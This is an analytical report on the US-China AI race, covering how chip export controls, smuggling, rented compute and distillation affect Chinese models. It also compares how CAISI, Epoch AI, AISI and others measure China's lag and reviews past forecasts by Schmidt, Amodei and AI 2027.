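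The episode shows that once Washington loosened its limit on chip sales, Beijing's limit became the one that constrained them. It does not follow that Beijing would have kept American chips out if the United States had never restricted them. Chinese officials were responding to four years in which Washington had repeatedly changed what it would sell. They had reason to expect another change, so lifting a control in 2026 did not restore the market of 2021.

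The rise in prices is similarly hard to interpret. An H200 server cost three times as much in October 2026 as a year earlier, even though Washington had since allowed sales. Growing demand for AI and Beijing's import limits probably account for much of the increase. Still, companies that will pay 6 million yuan for a previous-generation server would clearly buy more chips if they could.

### Smuggled and rented chips

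Chips that reach China despite the controls bring its supply closer to what it would have been without controls. CSIS leaves smuggled chips out of its total for China because it could not quantify them. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

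Court cases give a minimum number of chips for particular schemes. The $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case would contain about 67,000 chips at the 2025 price for an eight-chip H200 server. Newer Blackwell servers are also on sale in mainland China, at more than 20 million yuan each, though the controls have never allowed Nvidia to sell them there.

Renting has probably supplied more. King estimates that it could add more than 60 per cent to China's compute, while 140,000 chips would add 7 per cent to a national stock of two million. But King's estimate rests on an assumption about the share of American cloud capacity that Chinese customers rent, and there is no public count of what they actually use. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the November rule requires foreign data centres serving Chinese companies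 to identify their end users, so regulators may soon have much better figures.

Illicit chips that add little to China's total compute can also make a large difference to one developer. If DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips in early 2025, another 50,000 would have doubled its compute but added only a few per cent to the national total. By the earlier formula for converting compute into time, that doubling is worth about three months.

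White House officials have said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to Froman's interview with McGuire. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* identifies the chips as GB300s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The government has not said how many there were. If the allegation is correct, China's best model of the year was partly a product of hardware that the controls were supposed to block, and its quality is little evidence of what Chinese companies can do on their own chips.

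### How much does distillation explain?

All three leading American developers have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, 3.4 million of them by Moonshot. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Fable, Anthropic's newest public model.

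McGuire points to two signs in K3 itself. K3 often says it is Claude when users ask its name, and its writing resembles Fable's. The name is weak evidence, because any developer who collects pages from the public web will pick up some of the large amount of text there that Claude wrote. The resemblance to Fable would be stronger evidence, since Fable was so new that little of its writing could have been online, but McGuire doesn't say how anyone measured the resemblance.

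K3's uneven abilities may also reflect training on Claude's answers. British and American government testers gave it ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses 41 security flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models 76.2 per cent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none. Yet K3 did well on general tests. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so copied answers would include few examples of hacking.

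Other explanations also fit the scores. Moonshot may have put less effort into K3's hacking ability, or lacked the compute for the extra training this requires. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing K3 with abilities that ordinary customers can't use.

Moonshot could have taken only a limited amount from Fable in particular, because it had at most about three weeks of access before it launched K3 on 16 July. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*) and then had to switch it off for more than two weeks. Three weeks is enough time to collect answers for the last stage of training, but most of the work on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters must have come earlier. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

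The amount of text is small too. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the total would be 17 billion tokens. Developers now train large models on more than ten trillion, so the copied text would be less than 0.2 per cent of that. The copied text could still matter a great deal. A base model learns most of its knowledge from the larger mass of text, and a relatively small number of good worked answers can then teach it to reason through problems and use tools. McGuire says that distillation replaces a significant part of training but not all of it, and that the rest still requires chips.

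Comparing the expected lag with the reported one gives a rough ceiling for distillation's effect. RAND's ratio of ten implies a lag of about ten months if both countries have equally good methods. McGuire's reported lag of six to eight months is two to four months shorter. Distillation could account for all of that difference, or only part of it if RAND missed some smuggled or rented chips. It could be making up for more if Chinese methods are worse than American ones in other respects. Chinese developers would presumably have copied American models even if there had been no controls, so they would still have had this help.

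### Have the controls helped China?

Critics of the controls argue that a shortage of chips made Chinese companies more efficient, led them to release their models openly and brought customers to Huawei. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) offers the most systematic evidence for the first two claims.

They looked at forks, which are copies that developers make of software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, in the weeks around four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 a week per project among developers they associate with China, and by 0.012 among those they associate with the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited compute. They also found that after 2022 China overtook the United States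 in the number of papers on running AI with less computing power, for example by compressing models or adapting them to run on phones.

Both findings are weaker than they look. Jin and colleagues did not know where the GitHub users were, so they went by the time of day and counted all activity in hours 0 to 17, or 18 hours out of 24, as Chinese. GitHub normally records times in Universal Time, in which case "China" includes the whole European working day and much of the American morning. One of the four events was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidised American chipmaking. The comparison of papers uses their number rather than their share of all AI research, and AI research as a whole was growing faster in China than in the United States. Jin and colleagues claim only an association between the controls and these changes.

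There is better evidence that efficiency mattered to particular companies. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* describes how DeepSeek redesigned the way its models keep track of earlier text and activate only some of their parameters for each request. The changes cut the cost of running a model so sharply that they set off a price war in China. A company with plenty of chips would have had less reason to work so hard on efficiency. But companies that weren't short of chips cut costs too. Jin and colleagues cite Stanford's estimate that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024.

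To offset a halving of China's compute, scarcity would have to make Chinese methods twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. With methods improving fourfold a year, that equals six months of ordinary progress. Chinese companies would also have to keep the improvement to themselves, but DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American developers can apply them to many more chips. Scarcity may therefore have sped up progress in both countries without narrowing the gap much.

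Open release also has several possible causes. Alibaba published more than 100 models from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and Moonshot and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, moved towards open weights later. A company that lacks the chips to serve users worldwide benefits when others run its models, which fits the critics' argument. But Meta published weights without a chip shortage, and Jin and colleagues find that both governments were already encouraging open-source AI before the chip controls. Chinese companies might have released their models openly anyway, to win foreign users who distrust Chinese servers.

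The argument about domestic chips is harder to dismiss. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from about 95 per cent to zero. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) judged by August that the H200 had come too late because domestic chips had taken over. The usual reply is that Beijing wanted its own chips long before 2022. A national science plan of 2016 made technological self-reliance a priority. The five-year plan of 2021 did too, but it followed American restrictions on Huawei, so it is weaker evidence of what Beijing would have wanted without them.

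The 2016 plan shows that China had the ambition before the controls, but not how quickly it would have acted on it without them. Chinese cloud companies preferred Nvidia as long as they could buy from it, and Huawei had few large customers for its AI chips until the controls took effect. CSIS describes a precedent in phones, where Huawei built its own operating system after losing access to parts of Google's Android in 2019. It also describes a Huawei programme to remove American components from its whole chip supply chain, including the design software, where the company has had to start almost from scratch.

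The same controls have made Huawei's chips worse by cutting the company off from TSMC's factories and keeping the best lithography machines out of China. Without the controls, Huawei would probably have better chips and fewer buyers. Which effect is larger depends on the date. Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's that a few extra years of guaranteed customers will make little difference by 2028, but they could matter a good deal in the late 2030s. Beijing's treatment of the H200 also suggests that it would eventually have reserved some of the market for Chinese chipmakers even without American controls.

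### How large could the effect be?

The formula for the lag gives a rough range for how much extra chips would shorten China's lag. Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute worldwide. Suppose China has a tenth of that, or two million, which is close to the ratios of nine and ten that Parrack and RAND use. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. The estimates below also assume that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and methods improve fourfold.

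| Change | China's compute, in H100-equivalents | Lag shortens by |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies get 10,000 H200s each | 2.05 million | 3 days |
| The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong reach Chinese developers | 2.6 million | 1 month |
| All 879,000 licensed chips arrive | 2.9 million | 1.5 months |
| All 3.4 million requested chips arrive | 5.4 million | 4 months |
| China has 20–25 per cent of world compute instead of 10 | 4–5 million | 3.5–5 months |

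The last row comes closest to a world in which the United States never imposed controls. Nvidia said in 2023 that China had historically provided 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Under the row's assumptions, China would have kept that share and the United States would have had correspondingly fewer chips. That share may be too high, because American companies' spending has since grown enormously. At the 2025 server price, 3.4 million H200s would cost about $126 billion. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than $35 billion worth of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, at list prices, according to an October 2026 Reuters report cited by AsiaOne. That much money would buy fewer than a million H200s, which would shorten the lag by less than two months.

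One to five months is therefore a reasonable range for the direct effect of more chips. The total effect could be larger if Anthropic is right that the benefits of compute compound, since Chinese researchers would have run more experiments since 2022 and might have better methods by now. It could be smaller if distillation already keeps Chinese models within a certain distance of the frontier, or if scarcity made Chinese developers more inventive. An effect close to zero is hard to reconcile with what the developers say and what they will pay for a server, but the results of policy changes so far don't rule it out.

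China would need four to seven times its present effective compute just to close its lag of six to eight months, and none of the changes in the table would give it more than about three times. Mast's prediction could still come true if Beijing concentrated the chips in a single project. A project with 20 to 25 per cent of the world's compute would have more than Google, which has 15 per cent, and would be one to two months ahead if its methods were equally good. Beijing has shown no sign of pooling its companies' chips on that scale.

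## How far behind are Chinese models, and how is that measured?

Most estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones, and McGuire's figure of six to eight months is within that range. But one popular ranking implied a lag of about six weeks in July, and other measures express the gap as a percentage, which fell to 3 per cent in October. Most of these differences come from how each organisation measures the gap, so a forecast that starts from a lag in months depends on which method was used.

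### Item response theory

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, published test scores in December 2025 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, but did not convert them into a time lag. The model scored 89.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge, against 89.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5, but on a set of hacking problems it scored 40 per cent against GPT-5's 73.5. A simple average of such scores would give a point on an easy test the same weight as a point on a hard one.

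For its 2026 reports CAISI used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that places models and tasks on one scale. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, in the same units. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at it. Each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, and each 200-point increase by about three. A model 400 points above the task's difficulty therefore has a 91 per cent chance, and one 400 points below has a 9 per cent chance. Chess ratings use the same formula, with an opponent in place of the task.

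CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from a table of which models solved which tasks. Software adjusts all the numbers until the formula fits the table as well as it can. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. Only differences between scores have a meaning, because adding 500 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same.

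CAISI then plots the abilities of each country's best models against their release dates. The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart between a Chinese model and the point where American models reached the same ability.

### CAISI's results for DeepSeek and Z.ai

In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It scored models on a scale built from the results of 35 models on 16 tests in five equally weighted fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 scored 800 points, plus or minus 28, and performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 would have a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 solves half the time.

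Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the lag was six months. On hacking tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of just over four months.

The gap varies a great deal from test to test. These are percentage scores from the two evaluations:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
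|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 81 | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (mostly secret questions) | Abstract visual puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |

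Both Chinese models beat Opus 4.6 on mathematics but are far behind it on PortBench. CAISI's July list of tests does not include the abstract puzzles, on which V4 had done badly, so part of the fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six may come from the change of tests.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI has a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also fits an ability to each model and a difficulty to each test, but adds a slope for how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones. Using data from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longest lag followed GPT-4, released in March 2023, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

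For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The time between the two dates is the lag for that day. Epoch AI averages the lag over all these days, so one new model changes the average very little.

The closest update compares open-weight models with closed ones instead of China with the United States. The two comparisons are similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag was six months. Even six months is probably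 a slight underestimate, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies hold back some of their best models.

Much of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate of four to six months and CAISI's of eight comes from their starting points. CAISI counts from August 2025, when GPT-5, the American model that V4 resembles, was released. Epoch AI counts from when an American model first clearly surpassed that level, which on its scores was Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. By Epoch AI's method, a Chinese model equal to GPT-5 in late April 2026 was five months behind. Both descriptions are accurate, but a forecaster who compares an earlier CAISI figure with a later one from Epoch AI could report that China had gained three months when the gap had not changed.

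Small revisions to the scores can also change the measured lag by months. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. After Epoch AI refitted the index with more results, the difference was 0.8 points, which counts as equal under the one-point rule. That would cut China's lag on the day V3.2 came out from about seven and a half months to about four.

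### Backward and forward gaps

CAISI and Epoch AI both measure the gap backwards, as the time since the United States first had a model as good as China's current best. A forward gap is the time China will take to match today's best American model. It is more useful for a forecast, but it requires a prediction.

In July the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both gaps for Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* K3 was between two American models from February and March on Epoch AI's scale, so the backward gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The strongest American model was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April. Extending the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 expected them to reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, a forward gap of 11 months, with a 90 per cent range of about nine to 14.

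Suppose the best American model is G points ahead of the best Chinese model, American models have been gaining u points a year, and Chinese models will gain c points a year. The backward gap, which is the time since American models were at China's current level, is G / u years. The forward gap, which is the time Chinese models will take to reach the current American level, is G / c years. If G is 8, u is 16 and c is 12, the backward gap is six months and the forward gap is eight months. The two gaps are equal only if both countries' models improve at the same steady rate.

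A sudden American advance makes the forward and backward gaps diverge much further. It raises G, and therefore the forward gap, as soon as the new model appears. The backward gap doesn't change until Chinese models are good enough to compare with models released after the advance. For example, K3's backward gap would have been the same if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview.

The 11-month figure is rough because scaling01 had to estimate both models' index scores. Mythos Preview's score of 161 could have been anywhere from 158 to 166. At the rate Moonshot's models have been improving, an error of three points would move the date by about two and a half months.

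The gap in Anthropic's better scenario for 2028 is a forward one: the time until a Chinese model matches that year's American releases. Its estimate of the lead in May 2026 is closer to the backward measurements, so part of the lead's growth from several months to 12 to 24 months may come from comparing two different quantities. By scaling01's estimate, the forward gap was already close to 12 months in 2026.

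### Gaps in per cent

Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The percentage comes from voting on LMArena, where the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's score. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, quotes Stanford's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed" in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

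Arena's points follow the same kind of formula as CAISI's, with the other model's rating in place of the task's difficulty:

P(the American model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39 / 400)) = 0.56

So voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. That is a small lead, but 2.7 per cent is a poor measure of it, because the percentage depends on where Arena chose to start its scale. If every model had 1,000 points fewer, the scores would be 503 and 464 and the lead would be 8.4 per cent, but the American model would still win about 56 per cent of the votes.

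The same arithmetic gives absurd results on other scales. In CAISI's May evaluation, GPT-5.5 was 58 per cent ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On Epoch AI's index, it was 4 per cent ahead of Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in the same week as V4. These percentages would make the American lead 13 times as large on CAISI's scale as on Epoch's.

Arena votes also record which answer people prefer, which is an imperfect measure of ability. Many questions that people ask a chatbot are easy for every leading model, and the vote then depends on tone or layout. Two models can therefore nearly tie on Arena and still differ greatly on difficult work. To convert the 39 points into months, an analyst would also need to know how quickly the best models gain Arena points.

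Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also publishes the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that it fell to 6 per cent in June, from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily reports that it was about 3 per cent by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

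A percentage gap makes more sense if the underlying scores are shares of tasks solved, since zero then means a model solved nothing. But its meaning still depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose the best American model solves 80 per cent of the tasks and the best Chinese model solves 6 per cent fewer, or 75.2 per cent. The Chinese model then fails about a quarter more often. If the American model solves 95 per cent, the same 6 per cent gap puts the Chinese model at 89.3 per cent, so it fails more than twice as often. As both countries' models approach 100 per cent, the percentage gap has to shrink, whether or not China is catching up on harder tasks.

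The fall from 15 per cent to 3 is evidence that Chinese models improved relative to American ones on whatever Bloomberg Intelligence measured, but it doesn't show that the lag in months also fell to a fifth.

### Why the measures disagree

The measured gap depends most on the choice of tests. For Kimi K3, scaling01 got a backward gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's scale. Tests of agents and short programming tasks made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. Artificial Analysis chooses the weight of each test, whereas Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate how informative each test is. scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a good guide to everyday usefulness but not to general ability.

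The gap looks even smaller on the tests that developers choose to publish. DeepSeek's results put V4 level with American models that were about two months old, and Z.ai's placed GLM-5.2 between two Anthropic models from April and May 2026. Of the 35 tests that Moonshot published for K3, 24 covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered hacking, biology or chemistry. Companies everywhere advertise their best results, so this selectivity is no reason to think the scores are false, but the scores can't establish how far behind the models are overall.

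Some tests have become too easy to separate the leading models. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent or more on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's recommended instructions on how to lay out an answer, its mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, which is more than the difference between V4 and GPT-5.5.

Public tests can also leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to them. GLM-5.2 scored four points below Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 18 points below it on PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. Leaks or tuning could explain the difference, but PortBench's tasks are also longer and different in kind, so GLM-5.2 may simply be weaker at them.

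Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese technology column, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a programming test for agents in October, against 66.4 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were weaker at more demanding reasoning and at using tools.

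Chinese models tend to lag further behind on longer tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks that require many steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the model four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. A model may also stop halfway because it lost track of a long plan, not because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step.

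Testers also have to limit how much text a model can produce while it works. CAISI allowed a million tokens for each PortBench or hacking task, counting output in full and input at a large discount. Such a limit puts wordier models at a disadvantage. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model produced 150 million tokens over the whole index, compared with a median of 87 million.

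Chinese models would do better if tests limited spending in dollars instead of tokens. On one of AISI's simulated networks, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The money for one Opus run would pay for about 70 V4 runs. But more attempts help only on tasks that a model can sometimes solve, and V4 got less far on this network than an American model seven months older. Token limits don't seem to explain the lag on AISI's short tasks either. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million per task and used a larger set of tasks, the Chinese models still matched the same American ones.

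A company may have a model for weeks before releasing it. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting from internal use would lengthen the American lead, although Chinese companies also finish models before they publish them. The lag between public releases is the right measure for customers, but internal dates matter more for judging which country could first use AI to speed up its own research.

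### Objections to CAISI's method

One objection is that CAISI could have picked tests on which Chinese models do badly. It belongs to the same department that administers the chip controls, and a large American lead could help to justify them. CAISI replies that it committed to its tests in advance and didn't select any based on results. But tests fixed in advance can still favour one side. For instance, CAISI gives a fifth of the weight to abstract puzzles, and other testers might weight them differently.

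Independent results offer better reassurance about CAISI's findings. AISI used its own hacking tasks and also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI, a private organisation, estimates a different lag from CAISI's, but most of the difference disappears when both count from the same event.

Critics can also object to reducing a model to one number. CAISI's formula assumes that a single ability explains success at both mathematics and hacking, and that every task separates strong from weak models equally sharply. The first assumption is only roughly true, since V4 beats Opus 4.6 on mathematics but loses badly elsewhere in the table above. CAISI says it chose this version of item response theory because it is simple and predicts results well. Epoch AI's slope relaxes only the second assumption. Separate lags for each field, such as CAISI's for hacking, are more informative when a model's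 abilities are so uneven.

CAISI runs the Chinese models on its own servers from the published weights, and a mistake in the set-up could make them look worse than they are. To check for such mistakes, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2 it used a compressed version of the weights, but Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its own customers. Small discrepancies remain. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24 per cent in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published two weeks later.

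AISI concedes its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. A determined user could adapt such a model for one purpose, which is harder with a closed model. As in the tests of K3, CAISI switched off some safeguards on the American models when it compared them with GLM-5.2. This is reasonable for measuring what each country can build.

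The stated margins of error don't account for these choices. If GPT-5 scored about 800 points, like DeepSeek's V4, the American frontier rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months to GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. CAISI's margin of 28 points for V4 would then equal about half a month of progress, while DeepSeek's choice of tests changed the measured lag by six months.

### Readings as of December 2026

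Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. The model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, fourth among all models. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to 佘, Artificial Analysis expected the gap between the best open-weight and closed models to fall from 12 points to 3 once the weights were out.

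EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), dated 4 December, reports a larger gap, with K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47 points, 11 to 12 behind the leaders. Those figures match those of the best open-weight model before K3.1 Pro, so EconoTimes probably confused the two, though Artificial Analysis may also have changed its tests. The three-point gap is better supported, but it dates from October, and any stronger American model released since then would widen it.

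AISI's more recent *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models' hacking ability on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, about four and a half months before K3.1 Pro. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

All lags in the table are backward gaps unless otherwise noted. CAISI's latest overall lag figure, for GLM-5.2, predates both K3 and K3.1 Pro.

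| Source | What it compares | Date of reading | Latest reading | Earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 6 months | 8 months (May 2026) |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4 months | – |
| AISI | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | About 4.5 months | 4–7 months (July 2026); 6–10 months (most of 2025) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average | – |
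| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter rule | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's scale | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months; forward gap 11 months | – |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months | – |
| Artificial Analysis, as reported by 佘 | Best open-weight and closed models | October 2026 | 3 points | 12 points (before K3.1 Pro) |
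| Stanford AI Index | Votes on Arena | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent, or 56 per cent of votes for the US model | 1.7 per cent (February 2025) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported by China Daily | Best Chinese and American models | October 2026 | About 3 per cent | 6 per cent (June 2026) |

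## Have the forecasts been borne out?

Forecasts about chips have held up better than forecasts about models. Analysts came close on China's share of the world's AI compute and on Huawei's output. Estimates of how far Chinese models lagged have been much less reliable. Some overstated the gap by a year or more, and people have repeatedly announced a Chinese lead that did not exist. No forecast that a Chinese model would take the lead by a certain date has come true. Anthropic's date of 2028 is more than a year away, but events since May 2026 already bear on several of the claims behind it.

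### Eric Schmidt's estimates

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in November 2017 that the United States would stay ahead for five years and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly", according to the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017). The United States did stay ahead for those five years. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap since then, but they still haven't closed it nine years after the forecast.

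In May 2024 Schmidt put the American lead at two to three years (Analytics India Magazine, *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*). In an interview, he called that "an eternity" in his world (CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*). That estimate was already too long. A Chinese model passed GPT-4 that month, 14 months after GPT-4's release, and that was the longest lag Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025.

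In November, Eric Schmidt told a Harvard forum that the United States was falling behind China, the opposite of what he had said there a year earlier (Mao and Patel, 2024, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*). He credited Chinese subsidies and electricity, and said that cutting off chips had "worked for a while" until Chinese firms built powerful chips of their own. He was wrong about both models and chips. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's V3, released a month later, came close only to American models seven to ten months older.

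Schmidt was more careful in a Bloomberg interview about his new book. He said he had believed China was two to two and a half years behind until Alibaba's Qwen and another Chinese model proved him wrong. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him as saying that China had caught up or was "very close behind", and the second description was about right.

Schmidt's estimate of the gap changed by more than two years within six months, while the measured lag stayed between four and 14 months. He seems to have been reacting to individual releases, which are a poor basis for a forecast.

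### Amodei's expectations for 2026 and 2027

Amodei's central prediction in January 2025 was that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, so it could still prove correct. Such AI had not arrived by October 2026, when OpenAI's agents needed help with more than half of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

He was right that American companies would have millions of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. Five American companies together owned more than 70 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from companies like these.

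It is harder to say whether China got millions of chips, which was Amodei's condition for a world with two AI powers. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had a little under two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. CSIS's projection of 4.6 million individual chips, many of them weakened versions, would easily meet the condition. But Amodei based his threshold on what one extremely capable system would need, and China's chips are spread across many companies, so the condition should have specified whose chips counted.

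Amodei also underestimated smuggling. He thought $10 billion of trade would be hard to hide and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. AI 2027's compute supplement gives $25,000 as the cost of owning one H100-equivalent in 2025. At that price the median estimate comes to about $16 billion, although the price includes more than the chip.

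The trade was indeed hard to hide. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also points to customs records, in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. But the chips still arrived, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that they make up about a third of China's compute.

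One of Amodei's predictions has clearly failed. He wrote that the industry was at a "crossover point" where several companies could produce good reasoning models, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more on training. Eighteen months later, in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert ranked the eight companies with the best models. Three were Chinese, and two of those, Moonshot and Z.ai, ranked above Google DeepMind. The failure matters because the case for chip controls also assumes that rising costs will shut out developers with less compute.

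### AI 2027's forecasts for China

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) made unusually specific forecasts for mid-2026. It predicted that China would have about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute and make chips about three years behind the best, and that its leading company, called DeepCent in the paper, would be about six months behind the leading American one.

The compute figure was close. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs and production data that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. Epoch AI's April count of chips by owner gave Chinese companies just over 5 per cent, but it left out smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points. Neither figure is meant to measure the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent, so the share they use could well be 12 per cent.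 The supplement's forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025 was also close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million.

The forecast slightly overestimated Chinese chips. According to Feith, Huawei's newest Ascend chip in early 2026 still fell short of an Nvidia chip from 2022, so Huawei was more than three years behind Nvidia.

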